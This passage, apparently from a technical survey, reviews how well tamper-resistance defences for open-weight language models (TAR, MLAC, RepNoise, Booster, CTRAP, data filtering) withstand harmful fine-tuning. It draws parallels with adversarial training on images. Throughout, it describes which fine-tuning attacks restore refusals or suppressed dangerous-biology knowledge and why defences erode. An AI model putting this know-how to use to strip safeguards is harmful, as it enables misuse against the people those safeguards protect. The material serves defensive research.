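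Tamirisa and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered for biology:

| Version | Accuracy before attack | Average accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Adversarial phase only | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Full TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard hid the knowledge well until someone fine-tuned the model. The adversarial phase accounts for nearly all the resistance, as adding it lowered post-attack accuracy from 61.6% to 35.2%. With only the adversarial phase, the model was more accurate before an attack than after one, because the tamper-resistance loss applies only to weights that an attacker has already changed. The initial safeguard suppresses the knowledge in the model as released, which the tamper-resistance loss does not directly do.

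The drop of 26 points is also the best evidence that the first-order shortcut gives a useful direction, though no theorem supports it. If Llama-3 behaved like the one-weight example, 64 steps of fine-tuning would have undone nearly all of the outer loop's work. But the attacker's loss on a TAR model doesn't behave like a quadratic, where fine-tuning makes its fastest progress at the start. In one 1,000-step attack on TAR, the loss never fell below 7, and the model's entropy stayed close to the maximum for about the first 200 steps. The same attack restored the knowledge of a conventionally unlearned model in fewer than 20 steps. So the outer loop probably found a region where following the gradient gives the attacker little useful progress for many steps, at least in attacks like this one.

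The average of 35.2% combines very uneven results. After 18 of the 26 attacks, accuracy was at most 30%, which is close to guessing. After six others it was above 50%, and the most successful attack restored it to 68%, almost the level of the undefended model. An attacker only needs one method that works, so the average overstates the protection the defense would give in practice. Re-tests by other researchers also found the defense less dependable than the original experiments suggested.

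TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. For this use, Tamirisa and colleagues chose a tamper-resistance loss that is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, and ran 100 outer steps. They then measured how often adversarial prompts got a harmful answer out of the model. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, the rate was 63.9% for the TAR model and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3 chat model. But before any fine-tuning, the rates were 31.4% and 14.7%. A developer who used this version would release a model clearly more vulnerable to adversarial prompts in exchange for a modest advantage after an attack.

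## What limits the attacker: the perturbation ball and the fine-tuning budget

Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR against simulated attacks of 64 steps, then tested it against much longer ones, including some of 1,000 steps. Whether that was a fair test depends on how much an attacker is allowed to do. In research on images, the perturbation ball limits how much an attacker can change the input. It also keeps the correct answer fixed and makes perfect robustness a sensible goal. No equivalent limit for weights does all three.

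### What the ball does for images

Adversarial training keeps the original label for every altered picture, without anyone checking that it still fits. This works only if the alteration can't change what the picture shows. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class the same. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for comparing defences, limits the size of the change to values of $\varepsilon$ that researchers chose to keep the true class the same.

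The assumption that a small perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged sometimes fails. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network with 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. People also misclassified many of the attacked pictures that this network got wrong. Training a network to keep its answer constant can also go too far. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that changes which digit a person sees in a handwritten image while the defended network keeps its old answer. This attack could reduce a defended network's true accuracy to that of random guessing.

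If the ball around a frog picture contained a real picture of a cat, no classifier could be right about both, and perfect robustness would be impossible. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 is 0.031. The two most similar training pictures from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, so after any permitted change, a frog picture is still at least 0.181 away from every training picture of another class. After they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures, the gap between classes was more than twice $\varepsilon$ in all four datasets.

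Yang and colleagues also proved that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier remains perfectly accurate under every change of up to $r$. The classifier measures the distance from a picture to each class and picks the nearest. A picture altered by less than $r$ is less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so the answer can't change. The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible picture in each class, so it doesn't provide a way to train such a network, but it does show that 100% robust accuracy is possible in principle. People can still fail on some attacked pictures, since a picture can become unrecognisable without coming close to a real picture of another class.

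The ball also sets the same limits on the attacker in training and in testing, since Mądry and colleagues used one set $S$ for both. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the limits claimed for the defence. If a defence is claimed to resist changes of length up to 1.5, breaking it with longer changes may be informative but does not refute the claim. Without stated limits, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, because an unlimited attacker could do anything. One of their examples is an attacker who flips bits in the network's weights. Research on adversarial examples therefore made its problem well defined partly by excluding the kind of attack that open-weight models now face.

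### Attackers who ignore the ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that real attackers have little reason to stay in the ball. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and couldn't find a compelling one. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash could knock over a stop sign instead of subtly altering it, though papers often used the subtle alteration to justify the ball. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so has no original to stay close to. Somebody illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or re-film it crudely, because the viewers don't mind.

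These attackers have other kinds of constraints. The boxing match must remain watchable, and malware must still run and do its damage. The ball also isn't a good measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it counts as a large change under the usual distance measures.

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, accept that the perturbation ball doesn't match real threats well. They defend it as a minimum test, because a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. This defence is reasonable, but the same test is useful for weights only if there is a meaningful definition of a small weight change. Given such a definition, a safeguard that small changes destroy is certainly weak, because anyone who can change the weights at will can also change them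 slightly.

### Distance between weights

Suppose a network has two weights and multiplies a positive input $x$ by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. With $w_1=2$ and $w_2=3$, the output is $6x$. If we multiply the first weight by 10 and divide the second by 10, we get 20 and 0.3. The weights have moved a distance of about 18, but the output is still $6x$. Setting $w_2$ to zero would have moved the original weights by only 3, but would have made the output zero for every input.

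The rescaling also changes what an attacker can do inside a ball of fixed radius. With $\rho=0.5$ and weights of 2 and 3, the attacker can reduce the output from $6x$ only to about $4.3x$. With the same radius and weights of 20 and 0.3, the attacker can change the output to $-4x$. A defender could therefore make the same function look robust or fragile just by rescaling its weights.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that rescaling a network's weights can make the loss around a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. Their proof covers networks that use rectifiers, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. They were challenging the idea that flat minima generalise better, which also motivates SAM. The argument applies equally to defences that aim for a flat region of the loss,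 since the flatness may depend on how the weights are scaled. The same rescaling also works in the attention layers of language models, because these contain pairs of matrices that act only through their product.

Correcting for the scale of each layer wouldn't fully solve the problem. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that a large network's weights can change in other ways without changing its function. Tightly limiting the change in the model's outputs instead would rule out the attack itself, since a fine-tuning attacker wants to change the outputs. For images, the defender can limit the change to the picture while requiring the answer to stay the same, but no equally natural limit on the weights leaves a realistic attack possible.

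### New data and retraining from scratch

An attacker who perturbs inputs can't teach the network anything, because the weights are fixed and the attacker only searches for images on which the network fails. A fine-tuning attacker trains the model on data that may contain the knowledge the defender removed. Suppose a model answers questions about virology after an attacker has trained it on thousands of virology papers. We can't determine from post-attack accuracy alone whether the safeguard failed to keep old knowledge out of reach or the model learned the subject from the papers.

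In the extreme case, the attacker throws the released weights away, starts from random ones and trains a new model on whatever data they like. Nothing the defender did to the released weights can affect this. If $C(\theta)$ is the least an attacker must spend to get a useful model with the forbidden ability, given released weights $\theta$, then

$$C(\theta)\le C_{\text{scratch}}$$

where $C_{\text{scratch}}$ is the cost of training such a model from nothing. An attacker who can download another capable model without the safeguard may have an even cheaper option. So weights have no counterpart to the perfectly robust classifier of Yang and colleagues. The best a defender can hope for is that the released model gives the attacker no head start, which is what Henderson and colleagues aimed for with MLAC when they compared it with random weights.

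This limit leaves a lot of room for useful safeguards, because training a capable model from scratch is very expensive. But it means that safeguards can only make tampering more expensive, not impossible.

The defender also can't ensure that simulated attacks run as long as real ones, because the attacker decides how long to train after the defender has fixed the simulation's length and released the model. Zloczower and colleagues note that simulating longer attacks doesn't solve this, because the attacker can respond by training even longer.

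### Resistance as a cost

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare the problem to rating burglary safes. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert who attacks it for 15 minutes with a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating covers only that level of skill, those tools and that length of time. A claim about a model's safeguard could likewise include an attack budget and the kinds of attack it covers.

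Developers of existing defences specify some of the attacker's limits. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise, and its developers claim that it resists attackers who only fine-tune. They tested it with up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers and a small range of learning rates, and acknowledged that high learning rates break it. The claim for TAR covers fine-tuning of up to 5,000 steps. Neither claim covers other ways of editing weights, such as deleting some of them.

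A burglar has to open each safe separately, usually while worrying about being caught. Somebody who has downloaded a model can work on it in private for as long as they like, then publish the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards already exist. So the most important quantity is the minimum effort the first successful attacker needs. A defence that makes most attacks harder may still discourage casual misuse, but Qi and colleagues distinguish this from security against a determined attacker.

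The fine-tuning budget an attack needs is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the natural first one is the same attack on an undefended model. If a defended model is still harmless after 1,000 steps, the defence may have worked, or the attack may have been too weak to work on any model. We can tell which only by attacking the undefended model too. The defence's contribution is the extra budget the attack needs on the defended model.

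The other useful comparison is with a model that never learned the subject. If an attacker restores a suppressed subject in 100 steps, and a comparable model that never learned it needs thousands of steps on the same data, most of the knowledge must still have been in the defended model. If both need about the same amount of training, the safeguard works about as well as never having taught the model the subject. A defence could in principle do better by also making the subject harder to learn, as Glarou and Jaggi report for suppression during pretraining.

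Finally, an attack succeeds only if the attacked model is still useful. Zloczower and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general abilities. Malware authors face a similar constraint, since their program must still run after they disguise it. Defenders can therefore also try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Researchers have to measure general ability alongside harmfulness throughout an attack, because a model that has forgotten how to write sentences may score as low on harmfulness as one with a working safeguard.

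### A model that never learned the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built the ignorant model needed for this comparison. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and predicts). They left the data unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to dangerous biology for others. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A more selective version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

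They tried to measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that three other language models could all answer without seeing the question, which left 868 questions. They also scored models on a version of the test that never shows the answer options side by side.

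For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on scientific text about the removed subject, making two passes over the data for a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, which they report is more than ten times as many as the best existing safeguards applied after pretraining could withstand. In earlier studies, fine-tuning had typically undone such safeguards within several hundred steps. The comparison didn't include TAR, which they considered too compute-intensive and delicate to run.

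Fine-tuning the models on unrelated text, in this case Wikipedia articles, quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking, like unlearning, had only blocked access to the models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, because they had none to recover.

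Even so, 10,000 steps isn't a large budget in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors and used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the model's pretraining data. All the fine-tuning runs also used the same learning rate, so the experiment doesn't rule out the objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model may learn slowly only because of the attacker's settings. The experiment shows that a model that never learned the material resists this attack much better than one trained to suppress it, but it doesn't show how little compute a successful attack on the filtered models would need.

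Filtering also has limits as a safeguard. The filtered models could still answer questions about the removed subject when the relevant passage was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. A filtered model also makes most sense as a reference when the safeguard targets knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works better for whole fields of science than for simple tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. For a safeguard based on refusals, the undefended model is usually the better reference.

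### Fifteen defences and longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues studied refusals, and asked what happens if the attacker just keeps training. They first sorted the fifteen defences in their survey by what each tries to deny the attacker. Twelve are *anchoring* defences, which try to stop the model from becoming harmful. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, are *self-destruction* defences, which let harmful training proceed but try to make it ruin the model's general abilities. Their other classification, by the form of the training loss, comes down to how each defence represents the future attacker:

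| What the defender trains for | Defences | Where protection may end |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour under bounded changes | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Outside the bounded region |
| No usable information in activations on harmful text | RepNoise, KT-IPA | When fine-tuning builds new representations |
| A good outcome after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA | Beyond the training horizon |
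| Harmful progress that damages other abilities | SEAM, SDD | When fine-tuning breaks the link |

The boundaries between these approaches are loose. KT-IPA combines two of them, and LoX involves no training and instead strengthens the weight changes that safety training made. AntiDote trains against weight changes that a second network generates, so one could also call it a simulated attack, as the paper does in one passage.

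The self-destruction methods differ in how they make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in opposite directions, so a step that improves the model on one makes it worse on the other. SDD trains the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but unrelated text, in the hope that undoing this will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

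All fifteen defences assume a limited attacker, but nothing enforces those limits after release. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that resistance would weaken as an attack continued. They tested this by applying six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the undefended originals at the same rates.

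Each run used LoRA to fine-tune the model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes over the data, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points during training, the model answered 1,000 harmful questions that weren't in the training data. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. A set of 600 multiple-choice questions measured the model's general ability.

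In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model.

Every run showed a rise, but this is limited evidence because even a rise of 0.022 counts. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to how harmful the model was after three passes. The six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

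Other cases were less clear-cut, as these results at the highest learning rate show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at end | Ability at release | Ability at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine with Llama-2 produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one released. CTRAP's trap worked only partly on Zephyr, because the model lost some ability but still became very harmful. The attack on VAA with Qwen3 left a model that performed near the level of guessing, so it would be of little use to the attacker.

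VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the erosion. VAA identifies which safety examples the model forgets in a trial attack, then emphasizes those examples while training under SAM-style changes to the weights. On Zephyr, harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defense lowered the model's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, a large loss of usefulness. Since VAA did much less well on the other models, it would be premature to treat this as a solution.

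Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They ran each combination with a single random seed, so they can't say how much a result would vary between runs. They used one dataset and one training objective. The attack was also limited to three passes, so VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer one. They measured general ability on the same 600 questions they had used to help choose the settings for four of the defences. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove dangerous knowledge, so they had to adapt it to protect refusals.

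The study tested Booster and CTRAP, which simulate only a single step of fine-tuning, but not TAR or MLAC, which simulate many. It is therefore good evidence that short simulations don't protect against long attacks, but it doesn't show how much simulating more steps would help.

The step counts in these studies are also hard to compare. Each step covered about 33,000 tokens in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, but at most about 4,100 in the 72 runs. The longer runs in the refusal study repeated the same 9,000 examples, so after the first pass they added training steps but no new information. A safeguard that withstands 3,000 steps of one attack could therefore fail within a few hundred steps of another.

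## How strong the simulated attack must be, and catastrophic overfitting

Booster and CTRAP train against one simulated step of fine-tuning, TAR trains against 64, and a real attacker may take thousands. Work on images suggests that this gap matters a great deal, because a network trained against a weak attack often resists that attack but no stronger one. Training against a strong attack also protects the network against many others.

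Strong simulated attacks give this broad protection only if three conditions hold. The simulated attack must come close to the worst permitted change, the real attacker must not be able to reach further than the simulated one, and the outer loop must not have an easy way to make the simulated attack fail while other attacks still work. All three are in doubt for weights, whereas for images the perturbation ball limits the attacker's reach and the other two conditions depend on the details of training.

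### Training against one step and against seven

Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 three times, once on clean pictures, once on pictures attacked with FGSM, and once on pictures attacked with PGD. With a radius of 8, FGSM moved every pixel by 8 in one step, while PGD took seven steps of 2. They tested each trained network on clean pictures and against both attacks.

| Training | Clean pictures | FGSM | PGD |
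|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network got every picture wrong against PGD, slightly worse than the network with no adversarial training, yet it looks excellent when tested only with FGSM. It is even more accurate on FGSM-attacked pictures than on clean ones, which should raise suspicion. FGSM computes its change from the correct label, so the change can give the label away, and the attack produces such a narrow set of pictures that the network can learn to recognise them. The training loss did not show this failure, since on attacked training pictures it fell to 0.0056, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.4% for the right class.

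The PGD-trained network's robustness depended much less on the exact attack used in training. The network classified 50.0% of pictures correctly when the test attack also had seven steps, and 45.8% when it had 20. Other settings didn't lower accuracy much further, and a 30-step attack that maximised a different loss left it at 46.8%.

The random-restart experiment, in which distant maxima had nearly the same loss, helps explain this. Mądry and colleagues also found that the loss levelled off after a few steps of each PGD run, and that the changes leading to different maxima were almost at right angles to each other. The loss dipped between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. An attacker inside the ball therefore has many ways to do about the same damage, and a few PGD steps are enough to find one. These results are good evidence that seven steps come near the worst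 case, although they can't rule out a rare, much higher peak that gradient methods miss.

### The sudden collapse

Seven-step PGD needs seven gradient computations for the attack before each update of the weights, and FGSM needs one. Because of this saving, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to FGSM in *Fast Is Better Than Free* to see how it fails. They tracked the errors of a network trained with FGSM under both attacks throughout training. At first the network became reasonably robust to PGD as well, so training on the weak attack produced some general robustness. Then, within a couple of passes over the data, its accuracy under PGD dropped to zero while its accuracy under FGSM kept improving.

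They named this *catastrophic overfitting*. The network suddenly loses robustness to strong attacks while its robustness to the weak attack used in training rises. The network for which Mądry and colleagues found 0.0% may well have been partly robust earlier in training.

Small changes to the inner attack determine whether the collapse happens. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a radius of 8 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

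| Inner attack during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

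Starting from a random point in the ball was enough to prevent the collapse at this radius. Even starting from the change computed for the previous batch, which is unrelated to the current pictures, gave 42.37%. The collapse returned with a step of 16, which is large enough to move a pixel from anywhere in the ball to its edge.

To decide when to stop training early, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images after each pass over the data, which took little compute. They stopped when accuracy on the attacked batch suddenly dropped. This preserved much of the robustness, but clean accuracy was lower.

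Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders need strong attacks only for testing, not for training. They had stronger evidence than test attacks alone that training against a one-step attack (FGSM) can produce real robustness. For small networks that read handwritten digits, they used an exact solver to determine whether *any* change of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could cause an error. The solver proved that the FGSM-trained network stayed correct under every such change on 96.8% of pictures, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained network.

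The success is fragile, though. With the same fast training schedule, seven-step PGD still scored 4.6 points higher than the best one-step version on CIFAR-10. An earlier method also combined FGSM with a random start, but used a smaller step and a narrower range of starting points. It averaged 34.6% on handwritten digits over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 36 points. With so much variation, changing the seed could probably make the difference between a robust model and one with almost no robustness.

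*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) showed that larger radii also brought the collapse back. Training with the random-start method at a radius of 8 gave 46.1% robust accuracy, but training at 12 and still testing at 8 gave zero. Two-step PGD also collapsed at large radii. A one-step attack can be enough for training, but a defender who relies on it has to keep checking the model with a stronger attack.

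### Why the one-step attack stops working

FGSM finds the worst change if the loss is nearly straight across the ball, but nothing in the outer loop keeps it straight. Suppose that raising one pixel by $\delta$, for $\delta$ between 0 and 8, gives a loss of

$$L(\delta)=0.1+0.2\,\delta\,(8-\delta)$$

The slope of the loss at the original picture is positive, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full 8. The loss at $\delta=8$ is 0.1, the same as at the start, and the network gives the right answer a probability of 90%. PGD with steps of 2 stops at $\delta=4$, where the loss is 3.3 and the probability is below 4%. A defender who trains only on FGSM pictures never sees this higher loss.

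The outer loop can therefore reduce its loss either by making the network robust across the whole ball or by bending the loss so that the big step jumps over the peak. In collapsed networks, the loss appears to have bent. Several studies that de Jorge and colleagues review found that it was strongly curved, with a sharp peak along the FGSM direction. De Jorge and colleagues also found that the gradients with respect to the picture grew by several orders of magnitude after the collapse.

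Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tried to keep the loss straight directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradient at a picture points in a different direction from the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a random change inside the perturbation ball. If the loss is a straight line, the two gradients are the same and the penalty is zero. In the one-pixel example, the slope is positive at 0 and negative at 6, so this pair of points gets a penalty of 2, the maximum. GradAlign prevented the collapse in the settings its inventors considered. But it requires differentiating a gradient, so training takes about three times as much computation as plain FGSM, according to de Jorge and colleagues.

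Their own remedy, N-FGSM, takes less computation. It first adds random noise to the picture, typically up to twice $\varepsilon$ per pixel, and then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy picture. Earlier random-start methods projected the result back into the ball, which often cancelled part of the step, but N-FGSM skips this projection. In the one-pixel example, suppose the noise lowers the pixel by 4 and the loss also rises from there. The step of 8 then ends at the peak, $\delta=4$, so the defender sees the high loss and can train the model to reduce it.

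N-FGSM avoided the collapse on all three small-image datasets in the main comparison and matched or beat GradAlign with a third of the compute. The noise has to match the step size. With noise of up to $\varepsilon$, robust accuracy was 49.68% at a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ but fell to zero at $1.5\varepsilon$. Training against ten-step PGD still gave higher robust accuracy, and its lead grew with the radius, so noise does not fully replace a strong attack.

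### Causing the collapse with planted patterns

Researchers agree less on why the loss bends. Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM trains the network only on the corners of the ball, so it never learns about the interior. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that PGD training restricted to the corners doesn't collapse. They suggested that random starts help by making the average change smaller, but N-FGSM later prevented the collapse with larger changes.

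Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, argued that observation alone can't settle the matter, so they tried to cause the collapse deliberately. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own faint pattern and added it to every picture in that class:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

The pattern $v(y)$ has a value of +1 or −1 at each position, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The pattern identifies the class perfectly and is easy to learn, but it is robust only if $\beta$ is large enough. For example, with $\beta=8$ and $\varepsilon=6$, an attacker can reduce the pattern's strength from 8 to 2, which may be too weak to detect against the rest of the picture.

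On the original images, FGSM training at a radius of 4 or 6 didn't collapse. Adding patterns much weaker than the radius made little difference. Patterns much stronger than the radius made the network robust, since it could classify images by the pattern alone. But when the pattern was about as strong as the radius, robust accuracy fell to zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found the same effect on other image datasets, with a larger network, and with a different way of measuring the size of a change.

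They also tested networks on pictures with the patterns swapped between classes, to find out which information each network used. A network trained without any attack followed the patterns and got almost every picture wrong. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original content. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed around the eighth pass over the data, after which it relied on the patterns alone.

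Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overfitting is a learning shortcut. The network replaces robust features that are hard to learn with easier, non-robust ones, and the curved loss prevents FGSM from exposing the change. Their experiment is stronger causal evidence than the earlier studies because it varies only the suspected cause. It shows that easy, non-robust features can trigger the collapse, though there might be other triggers in ordinary photographs.

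### Longer simulated attacks on weights

Tamirisa and colleagues ran an experiment much like the comparison between FGSM and PGD training. They trained TAR models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on held-out biology text. Each time, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau before dropping. Longer simulated attacks made the plateau higher and made it last longer. They note that Henderson and colleagues had also found that longer inner loops made MLAC more robust at test time.

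As in the work on images, stronger simulated attacks gave more protection, but for weights the protection increased much more gradually. FGSM training on images at a radius of 8 gave no protection against PGD, whereas even eight simulated steps of fine-tuning gave weights some protection against a far longer attack.

A likely reason is that a short fine-tuning run is also the beginning of a longer run with the same settings. If the attacker's loss is still high after eight steps, the attacker has to continue from there, so obstructing the early steps can delay the rest of the run. An FGSM step, however, isn't the beginning of a PGD attack. FGSM moves a pixel by 8 at once, while PGD first moves it by 2, to a point that an FGSM-trained defender may never have seen.

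Attacks on images also gain little from extra steps once they approach the worst change in the ball, but fine-tuning has no such limit. TAR's resistance was still improving at 64 steps, the longest simulation in the comparison, so we can't tell from this experiment how many steps would be enough. Simulating 500 steps in each of TAR's 750 outer steps would require much more compute, because it would take 375,000 steps of fine-tuning instead of 48,000.

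The comparison gives the attacker's loss but not WMDP accuracy, so we can't tell how much usable knowledge each attack restored. A longer simulation also provides more points at which to measure the tamper-resistance loss and uses more total computation, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training and not from the longer horizon.

Like the FGSM-trained classifier, the refusal version of TAR did well against the simulated attacks in training but poorly against real ones. By the end of training, the attacked model preferred a refusal to a harmful answer nearly every time throughout the 64-step simulated attacks. The real attacks made ten passes over 541 other examples, which is about 170 steps at the most common batch size. Afterwards, adversarial prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time. The real attacks also used different data and a different measure of success, so their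 length may not be the only reason for the gap.

Unlike PGD runs from different starting points, different fine-tuning attacks also show no sign of doing similar damage. TAR's biology accuracy ranged from near chance to 68% depending on the attack, so one or a few simulated attacks can't represent the worst case.

### Defences that simulate a single step

For a simulated step of fixed length $\alpha$, Booster's penalty is

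$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\|_2}\right)$$

For a small $\alpha$, this is roughly $\alpha$ times the length of the gradient, so the defender mainly reduces the slope at the released weights, which can slow an attack. But a small flat area with a steep slope just beyond it satisfies the penalty as well as a wide flat area does. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the loss starts to fall steeply at a distance of 0.2, the simulated step never reaches the steep part, while a real attacker may need only a few extra steps to get there.

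Booster's erosion in the 72-run study fits this explanation, but other kinds of defence eroded too. Testing whether the single step caused the erosion would require comparing versions of Booster that differ only in the number of simulated steps.

AntiDote (2026) trains a network to act as the attacker. If the defender finds a trick that defeats the attacker's current weight changes, the attacker can learn to produce others, so the simulated attack is less likely to become outdated. Henderson and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale by tuning the attacker's learning rate in their outer loop. But a learned attacker is limited by what its network can generate. The changes it produces in one go may not resemble the result of hundreds of fine-tuning steps, so resistance to the generator doesn't guarantee resistance to a long attack.

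SAM may seem to contradict the need for a strong inner attack, because one uphill step usually works well. The reason is that its steps are short. If the loss has slope $g$ and curvature $h$ along the direction of the step, a step of length $\rho$ changes it by about

$$g\rho+\tfrac12 h\rho^2$$

A one-step attack uses only the slope, so it is accurate when the second term is small. With $g$ and $h$ both equal to 1, a step of 0.05 changes the loss by about 0.051, of which the curvature contributes only 0.00125. For a step of 2, the curvature contributes half of the change. For images, Mądry and colleagues noted that when $\varepsilon$ is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same changes as PGD. Near the end of training, the slope of a classifier's loss is usually close to zero, so the curvature matters more. This may be why Foret and colleagues found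 that SAM's single step became less accurate at that stage.

Foret and colleagues also designed SAM to improve accuracy, so an approximate search is good enough if it does that. But unlearning methods that use SAM as a defence have to withstand attackers who can move the weights much further than $\rho$. One step may still approximate the worst change within $\rho$, but that is little evidence of what larger changes would do.

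### Resistance only at the start of an attack

TAR's entropy loss avoids a failure that resembles catastrophic overfitting. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried having the defender raise the attacker's cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting text, up to a cap. The attacker's loss rose sharply at the start of the simulated attack but soon fell again. With the entropy loss, the defender eventually learned to block the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

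Without a cap on the attacker's loss, a defender has an incentive to concentrate on the beginning of the attack. If the defender maximizes the attacker's average loss over 16 points, a loss of 160 at the first point and zero at the other 15 is as good as a loss of 10 at every point, but it hardly hinders an attacker who keeps going. A cap removes most of this incentive, yet the cross-entropy version had the problem even with a cap. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value, rather than just raising its starting point. They offer this as an intuition, and their experiment doesn't establish why the capped loss failed to achieve it.

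Their adaptation of MLAC to language models also used a capped cross-entropy loss, since training often failed to converge without the cap. They put it through the same fine-tuning attacks as TAR:

| Subject | Undefended | Adapted MLAC after attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 50.6% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 33.6% | 27.1% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 35.1% | 28.6% |

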